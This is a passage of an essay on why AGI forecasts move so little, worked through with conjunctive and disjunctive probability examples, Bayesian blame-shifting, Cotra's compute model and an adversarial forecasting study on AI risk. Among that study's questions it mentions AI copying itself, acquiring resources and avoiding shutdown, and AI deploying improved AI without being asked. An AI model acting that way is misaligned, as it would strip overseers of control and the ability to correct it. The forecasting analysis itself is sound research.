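When forecasters learn they were wrong about something, they often change their AGI forecasts by only a few percentage points. Bias can cause this, but a perfectly consistent forecaster may do the same, depending on how her beliefs combine to give a date.

### Several conditions that must all hold

In a conjunctive forecast, several conditions must all hold for the event to happen. Suppose a sceptic and a believer agree that AGI will arrive by 2040 if and only if all three conditions in the table hold. Both treat the conditions as independent, so they multiply the probabilities.

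| Condition | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling keeps improving AI | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| AI can learn on the job | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Investors keep paying for computing power | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| All three, and so AGI by 2040 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

The believer then convinces the sceptic that scaling is certain to keep working. Her forecast rises to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. She is now more confident about scaling than he is, but her forecast has moved only a fifth of the way towards his, and her median date is still after 2040.

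Later concessions raise her forecast by more. If she also grants that AI will learn on the job, it rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and if she grants the investment too, it reaches 1. Accepting scaling adds 14 percentage points when someone doubts everything else, but 70 points when they have no other doubts. The same question can therefore be a weak crux for a person this year and a decisive one later.

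The believer's forecast, by contrast, can change a lot when one belief does. If he adopts the sceptic's probability of 0.3 for scaling and changes nothing else, his forecast falls from 0.77 to 0.26, because a single missing condition is enough to prevent AGI. So conjunction helps to explain why sceptics are hard to move, but not why believers are.

### The last requirement to arrive

Some forecasters think in dates instead of probabilities. Suppose one of them expects AI to automate programming in 2029, to learn on the job in 2034, and to show dependable judgement in unfamiliar situations in 2046. If AGI needs all three, she expects it in 2046. Automating programming two years early would not change that date, and neither would a machine that learned on the job tomorrow. Only news about judgement can bring AGI closer, and then only as far as 2034, when learning on the job would become the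 last requirement. (The slow step in a production process limits output in much the same way.)

A forecaster whose date depends on something other than software progress can underestimate that progress, as LEAP's experts seem to have done, and still have no reason to change the date.

The effect is less absolute when the dates are uncertain. Suppose she gives automated programming a 95% chance of arriving by 2040, learning on the job 80% and dependable judgement 30%, and treats the three as independent. Her forecast for AGI by 2040 is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 23%. It would rise to 24% if she learned that automated programming had arrived, and to 76% if she learned that dependable judgement had.

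The requirements may also affect one another. If automated programmers tripled the pace of all later AI research, the 17 years of work on judgement remaining in 2029 would take less than six, and AGI would arrive in 2034. Automating programming two years earlier would then bring AGI forward by 16 months. Lifland and colleagues reason roughly like this, while Tadepalli doubts that automated researchers would speed up the rest of AI research so much.

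### Several routes to AGI

Believers are harder to move if they see more than one way to reach AGI. Suppose one of them thinks that present methods have a 60% chance of producing it by 2040, and that some new method, which doesn't depend on them, also has a 60% chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84

If the forecaster learns for certain that present methods, including language models, will fail, his forecast falls by only 24 points, to 0.60, because the other route could still work. His median is still before 2040.

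Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Yudkowsky with an argument of this kind against Cotra's forecast of about 2050. Yudkowsky thought that if deep learning took that long to reach AGI, researchers would probably find something better in the meantime. AGI would therefore come sooner than Cotra expected, either because deep learning paid off quickly or because something else replaced it. Alexander thinks deep learning did pay off quickly, which is enough for Yudkowsky's argument even though the new paradigm has yet to appear.

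Two routes give much less protection if they share a requirement. Suppose both need far more chips, which have an 80% chance of being available, and each route has a 75% chance of working if they are. Taken alone, each still has a 60% chance (0.8 × 0.75). Together they have

0.8 × (1 − 0.25²) = 0.75

If the believer then learns that present methods will fail, but not why, he has to consider that a shortage of chips may be the reason. A shortage would make the new method fail too, so his forecast drops by half, to 0.375.

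### Shifting the blame for a failed prediction

A forecaster can also keep a central belief by giving up a less important one. A central belief rarely yields a testable prediction without an auxiliary assumption, a secondary belief about the circumstances. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of the beliefs is false. This is the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wrote that beliefs face observation "as a corporate body".

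When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet. This led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. In that case Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it.

Gershman (2019) explains how probability can divide the blame, drawing on work by the philosophers Jon Dorling and Michael Strevens. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that scaling keeps improving AI. She is 60% confident that a certain company has scaled up its new model competently. She treats these beliefs as independent, and together they imply that the model will be much better than the last. It isn't. If both beliefs were true, this could not have happened, and if either was false, it had a 50% chance of happening. She started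 with these probabilities:

- 0.54 that both beliefs are true;
- 0.36 that scaling works but the company failed;
- 0.06 that scaling has stopped working but the company did its job;
- 0.04 that both beliefs are false.

The disappointing model rules out the first possibility. The other three add up to 0.46 and predicted the disappointment equally well, so she divides each by 0.46:

P(scaling works) = 0.36 / 0.46 = 0.78

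P(company did its job) = 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13

When a prediction that rests on two beliefs fails, a forecaster mainly doubts the one she was less sure of. Suppose she gives AGI by 2040 an 80% chance if scaling works and a 20% chance otherwise. If her confidence in scaling drops from 90% to about 78%, her forecast falls only from 74% to 67%.

This may be more than an excuse, since according to gw, OpenAI really had failed to scale up its pretraining. Sceptics can reason the same way. A sceptic who was sure that machines learn inefficiently, but less sure that the ARC-AGI-3 games measure efficient learning, could respond to GPT-6 Astra's success mainly by trusting the games less as a test.

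How much of the blame the core belief escapes depends on how well the forecaster had checked the auxiliary assumption.

| Confidence in the core belief | Confidence in the auxiliary assumption | Core belief after the failure | Auxiliary assumption after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

If she had inspected the company's training run beforehand and been 95% sure it was sound, the same disappointing model would have cut her confidence in scaling to 31%. Two people who disagree about a test can therefore settle the auxiliary assumptions before they see the result, so that neither can blame those assumptions afterwards.

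The excuse also becomes less convincing with each failure. In this example, each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the core belief by the probability that the auxiliary assumption is false, here 0.4. The odds start at 9 to 1. After three disappointing models from three companies, each of which she had trusted at 60%, they are 0.58 to 1, so her confidence in scaling should be 37%. If it is still near 78%, she is giving the later failures too little weight.

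She must also apply her lower confidence in the company wherever else it matters. If she blames the company for one bad model, she has less reason to expect a good one from it next year. Otherwise she excuses the bad model but still forecasts as if she trusted the company as much as before.

Gershman uses the Bayesian account to explain much of people's resistance to contrary evidence, which psychologists usually treat as a flaw in reasoning. Someone who begins with a strong core belief and weak auxiliary assumptions should give up the assumptions first. The account doesn't establish whether the initial core belief was justified.

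### Linked beliefs should move together

The sceptic barely changed her forecast date when she revised her belief about scaling, because she treated her three conditions as independent. If they depend on one another, she should change the date much more.

Suppose the three conditions are linked as tightly as her numbers allow, so that if scaling keeps improving AI, the other two are certain to hold. Better models would keep investors paying, for example. Her forecast for AGI by 2040 would then start at 0.30, the probability that scaling keeps improving AI, and learning that it does would raise the forecast to 1.

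A more realistic sceptic might suspect that the believer has the right picture of AI in general. Say she gives his whole account a 25% chance, and if it is right, she accepts his numbers of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95. If it is wrong, she gives scaling 0.10, learning on the job 0.23 and investment 0.35. Averaged over both possibilities, her confidence in each condition is still 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. But her forecast for all three is

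0.25 × 0.77 + 0.75 × 0.008 = 0.20

When she learns that scaling works, she also gains evidence for his account, because he expected it to and she mostly didn't. Her confidence in the account rises from 25% to 75%, so she also considers the other two conditions more likely.

| How the sceptic's conditions are related | Forecast at first | After learning that scaling works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6% | 20% |
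| Linked by a 25% chance that the believer's account is right | 20% | 66% |
| Both other conditions certain if scaling works | 30% | 100% |

In the middle row, learning one fact moves her forecast four-fifths of the way to the believer's 77%. Tightly linked beliefs, like those in the worldviews Narayanan and Kapoor describe, should therefore make a forecast easier to move, provided the other side expected the news and her side didn't.

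One possible reason people's forecast dates move so little is that the beliefs are correlated only across people, as they were at the invented conference of engineers and economists. If the sceptic and the believer in the first table each treat the conditions as independent, good news about scaling won't change either one's mind about learning on the job.

The other possibility is that a person's beliefs do depend on one another, but the central one is held too firmly to change much. If the sceptic gave the believer's account only a 1% chance instead of 25%, and otherwise reasoned the same way, learning that scaling works would raise her forecast of AGI by 2040 from 2% to 15%. She would have followed the evidence correctly and still think it unlikely. Blaming an auxiliary assumption instead of the central belief can have a similar effect.

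The experiments on political opinion by Coppock and Green fit the first possibility better. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt looked more precisely for changes that spread from one attitude to others. They mapped the links between attitudes as a network and used it to predict which attitudes would change and by how much. They then ran two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each, questioning people more than once. In *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, Keskintürk (2025) counts both articles as evidence that a change in one belief spreads only weakly to others. He considers "cognitive intractability" a promising explanation: people may accept a new fact but find it too hard to work out everything that follows from it.

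A forecaster who builds a computer model has less of this difficulty, because the computer calculates the consequences. That may be one reason Lifland and colleagues moved their dates so much in November.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Treating linked conditions as independent can make a forecast badly wrong as well as hard to change. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six chances gives about 2%. After Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

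Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to describe three mistakes that people make when they break an event into stages:

1. They use the probability of each stage as things look today. They should use its probability in a world where every earlier stage has already succeeded, which may be a very different world.
2. They overlook other routes, so they count some stages as necessary when they aren't.
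3. They avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. If someone lists enough stages and never goes far above 50%, the product will be tiny for any event at all.

He adds that people rarely revise their beliefs enough when they only imagine a surprise. Someone who watched Trump win four stages would learn a lot about Trump and his voters, but it is hard to learn as much by imagining it.

The multiplication itself is sound if the probabilities are conditional:

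P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A sceptic who gives the believer's account a 25% chance should multiply 0.3 × 0.73 × 0.90 to get 0.20. She would give the last two conditions only 0.4 and 0.5 if she considered them separately. People tend not to write down 0.90 for a condition they would now give 0.5, because it looks overconfident.

Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in stages, but he gave only two examples of it going wrong. One of them, Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death, can't be checked yet. Kaufman replied that two cases were too few to establish a fallacy. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Others objected to the name because it lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding the mistake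 in it.

Listing routes can mislead in the opposite direction, by making success look too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. If each has a 3% chance, the total is 26%. Few people can tell a 3% chance from a 10% chance, so a believer who imagines enough routes can make almost any outcome look likely.

### Ten conditions for AGI by 2043

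In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an OpenAI engineer with a strong record in forecasting contests, made the best-known estimate of this kind for AGI. They wrote it for an essay contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. They estimated the probability of transformative AGI by 2043, which they defined as AI that can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions, estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held, and arrived at 0.4%.

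The last column below shows what their forecast would become if they granted one condition outright and kept the other nine figures.

| Condition, by 2043 | Their estimate | Forecast if this were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 0.7% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 0.7% |
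| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 0.9% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.6% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Wars don't prevent it | 70% | 0.6% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depressions don't prevent it | 95% | 0.4% |

Conceding any one condition raises the forecast to 2.5% at most. A forecaster would have to give each of the ten conditions about a 93% chance to reach even odds.

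Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple stage fallacy, and admitted that almost any list of ten probabilities will multiply to a low number. But they had described their conditions broadly enough to cover different kinds of AI, so they didn't think they had missed other routes. They had also tried to use conditional probabilities. For example, they gave a 46% chance that chip production would expand enough, and said the figure would have been far lower if they hadn't assumed a world close to AGI. They also thought war was more likely to cause disruption in such a world than in an ordinary one.

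The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the conditions can compensate for one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and more capable AI can work with worse robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by multiplying together each quantity's one-half chance of being above its own average. That gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. He also thought that a war or a shortage would usually delay AGI somewhat rather than rule it out, so forecasters should add up the delays instead of multiplying the probabilities.

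Sanders replied that the 70% for war already allowed for this, because it was their probability that war wouldn't push AGI past 2043, and they assumed that most wars wouldn't. They had also considered a wide range of computing requirements instead of a single threshold. These replies are fair, but they don't fully answer the point about compensation. Another commenter noted that a war over Taiwan might speed up AI research, while the list includes only the harm it could do.

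Part of the exchange shows how little a concession can change the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had estimated that matching the brain would take enormous computing power, which is why they gave low running costs only a 16% chance. Christiano objected that, on their figures, AI should still have been hopeless at human-level vision, but it was already good at it. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the requirement somewhat. But lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the 16% by only 10 to 20 percentage points and have little effect on the later conditions. Adding the full 20 points would raise the overall forecast from 0.4% to 0.9%.

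Sanders then suggested that their biggest disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. If AI soon does most of the research, it helps with algorithms, running costs, robots and chips all at once. Sanders acknowledged that his conditional probabilities would then look too low and too independent. A belief that affects many conditions can therefore matter far more than any one of them, even though it isn't on the list.

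### A setting that moved the date by years

Cotra's 2020 model estimates when developers will have enough effective compute to train a transformative AI. Kokotajlo spent months replacing settings in her spreadsheet with ones he found more plausible, and ended up with a median of about 2030 instead of 2050. Of the many settings he changed, the amount of computing power that training would require had the largest effect.

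In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) turned this disagreement into a question people could debate without studying the spreadsheet. He asked what developers could build with the ideas of 2020 and 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computing power, or a trillion times as much, and how likely it was that the result would be transformative. Someone who thinks this very likely should also think that transformative AI probably requires no more than a trillion times the computing power developers were using in 2020. Someone who thinks it unlikely must expect to wait for even more computing power or for better ideas.

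The structure of the model explains why its settings are so powerful. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year,

years to wait = log(required compute ÷ present compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

Alexander reports that Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, while later figures from the research group Epoch AI imply 10.7 times. A trillionfold increase from 2020 takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. At the slower rate, raising or lowering the requirement by a factor of ten moves the date by 1.8 years. Cotra's estimates of the requirement ranged over about 13 factors of ten, so a forecaster who favoured the low end could get a date many years earlier than one who favoured the high end.

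Alexander writes that correcting only Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current ones. John Crox assessed Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of 2030 when he used Epoch AI's figures. But dropping Cotra's strangest estimates of the requirement hardly changes the result, because the very high and very low ones cancel out. Kokotajlo's finding is consistent with this, since he moved the probability towards lower requirements instead of trimming both ends.

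Changing one belief can move the date by a decade or more if the rest of the forecast depends on it. A forecaster with a list of separate obstacles would change her date much less in response to the same news about algorithms. She might accept all of Cotra's corrected figures and still doubt that any amount of computing power would enable a machine to learn on the job.

One critic suspected that people like Kokotajlo start with an intuition about the date and then look for settings that produce it. Kokotajlo granted that people generally fit models to their intuitions, and that intuitions still play a central part in his own forecasts. He thinks working with the spreadsheet did change his mind about the date, but he finds it hard to be sure.

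## An experiment in finding decisive cruxes

Forecasters can also look for decisive beliefs by asking each other what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to do this over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Half were sceptics who thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity, and half were experts who thought it had a serious chance of doing so. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

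The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not when AGI would arrive. A catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The risk depends partly on when AGI arrives, but also on its goals and whether people could control it. The method also applies to timeline forecasts, but the results may differ in size. News about AI's abilities could greatly change someone's date for AGI without changing their view of whether AGI would kill everyone.

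The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from a tournament on existential risk that the institute had run in 2022. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. All but one would resolve by 2030.

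### Two measures of a crux

For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the forecast must be if the event didn't happen. In one of their examples, a concerned person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and the event a 20% chance. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The two possibilities average out to her present forecast:

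0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Value of information measures how much someone expects an answer to change her forecast, in either direction. The published figures correspond to this formula:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

where

- C is the event in the question, and U is the catastrophe;
- D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which measures how far a forecast moves from p to q, using logarithms to base 10.

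In the example, this gives 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. Learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to the same person. This is the maximum, so the question is worth about 5% of it. The researchers chose this example because it matches the best question for the median concerned participant. The median sceptic's best question was worth nearly 10% of the maximum.

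A question about an alarming event can have little value of information if the event is unlikely. If AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave those disasters only about a 0.2% chance, so the question's value of information was close to zero.

Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows two participants' answers, under pseudonyms the researchers gave them.

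| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two people's estimates into a single probability of 22.2% that evaluators would find the abilities. The expected gap is then

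0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

or about one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the question closes 5.35% of the gap. This was the median result among the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

If evaluators found the abilities, the gap between Blake's and Yael's forecasts would grow, because Yael's would rise by far more points. Blake and Yael expect to be closer mainly because the evaluators will probably find nothing, which would lower Yael's forecast a little.

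### Eight weeks of argument

Over the project, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as that group would have. Other adversarial collaborations have also changed few minds completely. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

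The questions that mattered most to one group mattered little to the other. The table gives each group's median value of information, as a share of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
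| The median superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked | 0.40% | 0.03% |
| The American economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Each group's best question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Nine sceptics answered the question about alignment researchers, who study how to give AI the goals people intend, and seven of them would not have changed their forecasts at all. One said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, their later doubts might not either.

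Questions about peers are less useful than their scores suggest, because anyone trying to settle the dispute would still have to find out what would convince the peers.

### Agreement about the century

The groups agreed closely on one forecast related to AGI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They may still have disagreed about when this would happen, because someone who expects such AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2085 could both give 90%.

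The two groups disagreed sharply about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI or find it too expensive. They gave a median 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

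Some of the 405-year difference may come from the wording. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would have "displaced" people if they relied on AI advisers that faithfully served their interests, or if they gradually merged with machines. But the groups also disagreed widely on a more concrete question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. As in the survey of economists, people could agree that powerful AI was coming but disagree about its effects.

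Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near. Learning that such growth had occurred would therefore be expected to push the median pair further apart.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to differences in outlook that go beyond AI. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly and doubted that events would follow anyone's theory. Concerned participants replied that past rates of change are a poor guide to something so new, and that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that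 people would survive alongside machines smarter than themselves.

Sceptics and concerned participants also both reasoned that many conditions are unlikely to all be met, but they applied this to opposite outcomes. Sceptics counted the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants counted the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. The researchers inferred these outlooks from discussions and written explanations, so the study can't establish that the outlooks were a common cause of the forecasts.

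### Why no question closed the gap

The researchers suggest that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to find one question that would bring them much closer, because if it existed, they would already disagree less. This reasoning holds only if they agree on how likely the event is. Each person's present forecast is the average of her two possible later forecasts, weighted by the probability she gives the event. If both give it the same probability, the expected gap afterwards is at least as large as the gap now. By Yael's estimates, for example, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. All the expected narrowing comes from Blake's lower estimate of what evaluators will find.

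When people disagree about whether an event will happen but agree on what it would imply, finding out can settle almost all of their disagreement. In another of the report's examples, Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and to below 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove about 99% of their disagreement. The 22 participants were evidently not like Alice and Bob, since the median sceptic would give catastrophe only a 1% chance even after the evaluators' most alarming finding.

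The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how much they could expect those forecasts to change. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise her forecast to 1%.

Another likely reason is that 2030 was too early. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and turned their ideas into 75 questions about the risk of extinction. Concerned experts rated questions about 2050–2070 at 5.9% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.63% for questions about 2030. Later questions have an advantage because some of them nearly describe the catastrophe's causes. The highest-rated question, at almost 15%, was whether in 2070 the world would still lack an AGI with the goals people intended.

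This limit should matter less for timelines. If one forecaster expects AGI in 2032 and another in 2050, the next few years cover much of the period they disagree about. The interviews also suggest that better questions exist. Eight skilled forecasters who were sceptical about the risk rated a selection of the new questions about 2030 as, on average, nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites.

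All the evidence available by 2030 could close more of the gap than the 5% from the best single question. The researchers did not ask how participants would respond to several answers at once. If ten questions each closed 5% of whatever gap remained, together they would close 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If all ten were signs of the same underlying fact, they might close little more than one would. Some people also had better cruxes than the median suggests. For one pair, the question about evaluators would close 23% of the gap.

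The answers were unstable. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but some in that group later lowered theirs because of the political response to GPT-4. After ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, the median concerned participant would have raised the forecast to 37% if the disasters happened, but after an hour the median answer was 17%, which was below their starting forecast.

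### What has happened since 2023

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, and nobody appears to have published scores for those that could have resolved early. One asked whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance, and the median sceptic 20%. The Riemann hypothesis has now been proved, so the answer is yes on any ordinary reading. Participants' answers in 2023 suggest this should hardly matter to them, since the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would be 0.12% and the concerned group's would be 20%.

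All the sceptics came from the 2022 tournament, about which more is known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions of this kind, superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

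Both groups were too pessimistic about AI, the superforecasters more so. But the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons. Accuracy barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risk, so a concerned expert can't yet use the resolved questions to show that people who share her views are better forecasters.

People can also give similar forecasts for different reasons. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* found that the two groups usually gave similar numbers but disagreed deeply in their written explanations. Some thought companies were building data centres because of a financial bubble, while others thought AI agents would soon earn enough to justify them. Asking about revenue from data centres might distinguish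 these views, whereas asking how many will be built would not.

### A pilot survey on faster AI research

METR's 2025 pilot with the institute came closer to testing cruxes for timelines. Its superforecasters, unlike its experts, thought a threefold speed-up in AI progress much more likely if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. METR concluded that AI doing this by 2027 would resolve most of the disagreement, because the gap between the two groups' medians would shrink from 12 points to 2.5.

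That holds only if AI succeeds. If it fails, the superforecasters' median should drop below its present 8%, because that figure averages the two possibilities. (Medians from such small groups may not average exactly.) The experts' median barely depends on the result, so it might stay near 20%, and the gap would widen. A question can therefore look like an excellent crux if you consider only one of its answers.

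METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the forecast requires a threefold speed-up over two years, so the finding does not settle it. Self-reports also suggest a speed-up but are weaker evidence. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and would multiply it by 2.5 a year later. METR suspects that such estimates are too high, and its own staff gave the lowest ones.

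The pilot also asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed AI progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap between them remained. Experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided about whether it implied AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events either way.

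## What moves a whole worldview

In the 2023 experiment on AI risk, participants expected the answer to the best shared question to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. If a single answer does so little, it must take many answers to change a worldview. Philosophers have offered two accounts of how this should work.

### Lakatos on research programmes

Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Each programme has a hard core of beliefs that its supporters refuse to give up, and auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Lakatos accepted these changes as long as they led to new predictions.

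Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its supporters predict surprising facts and some of these turn out to be true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it came back in 1758. In a degenerating programme, supporters only explain failures after the event. His example was Marxism, whose followers expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society and then had to explain why it happened in Russia.

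By this standard, the *AI 2027* team did well to publish numbers that others could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The team had predicted the direction of progress correctly but overestimated its speed. Narayanan and Kapoor give fewer dates, but they named two tasks at which AI would not clearly beat people, the kind of risky prediction Lakatos wanted.

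Lakatos never said when supporters should give up on a degenerating programme. He accepted that such a programme can recover, so sticking with it may be rational. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend replied that if waiting a little is reasonable, nobody can explain why waiting a little longer is unreasonable.

### Adding up small results

The Bayesian account avoids this problem because it asks for a degree of confidence instead of a decision to stay or leave. To compare two worldviews, a forecaster multiplies:

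odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ …

Each LR is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result on the first view divided by its probability on the second.

Someone might give the *AI 2027* account a 10% chance and the normal-technology account 90%, then see ten results that are each 1.5 times as likely if the first account is right as if the second is. One result raises her confidence in the first account to only 14%. But if the results are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and raise her confidence to 87%. She passes even odds at the sixth result. If she dismisses each result as too minor to matter, she will still be at 10% after the tenth.

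She could also make the opposite mistake and count one trend ten times. Suppose all ten results depend on whether AI progress is generally fast. Each has a 90% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it isn't. Fast progress has a 62.5% chance on the first account and a 25% chance on the second, so any single result is still 1.5 times as likely on the first.

| Results seen | Odds multiplied by, if independent | Confidence in the first account | Odds multiplied by, if one trend explains them | Confidence in the first account |
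|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 27% | 2.3 | 20% |
| 10 | 58 | 87% | 2.5 | 22% |

By the tenth result, she is practically certain that progress is fast. That certainty contributes a factor of 2.5, which further results of the same kind can't increase.

Evidence about AI often comes in clusters of related results. OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results on a single day in October 2026, but they aren't 700 independent reasons to expect AGI soon. A forecaster would learn much more from ten results in different parts of the dispute, such as hospital adoption, household robots and AI research.

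### How far the LEAP panel moved

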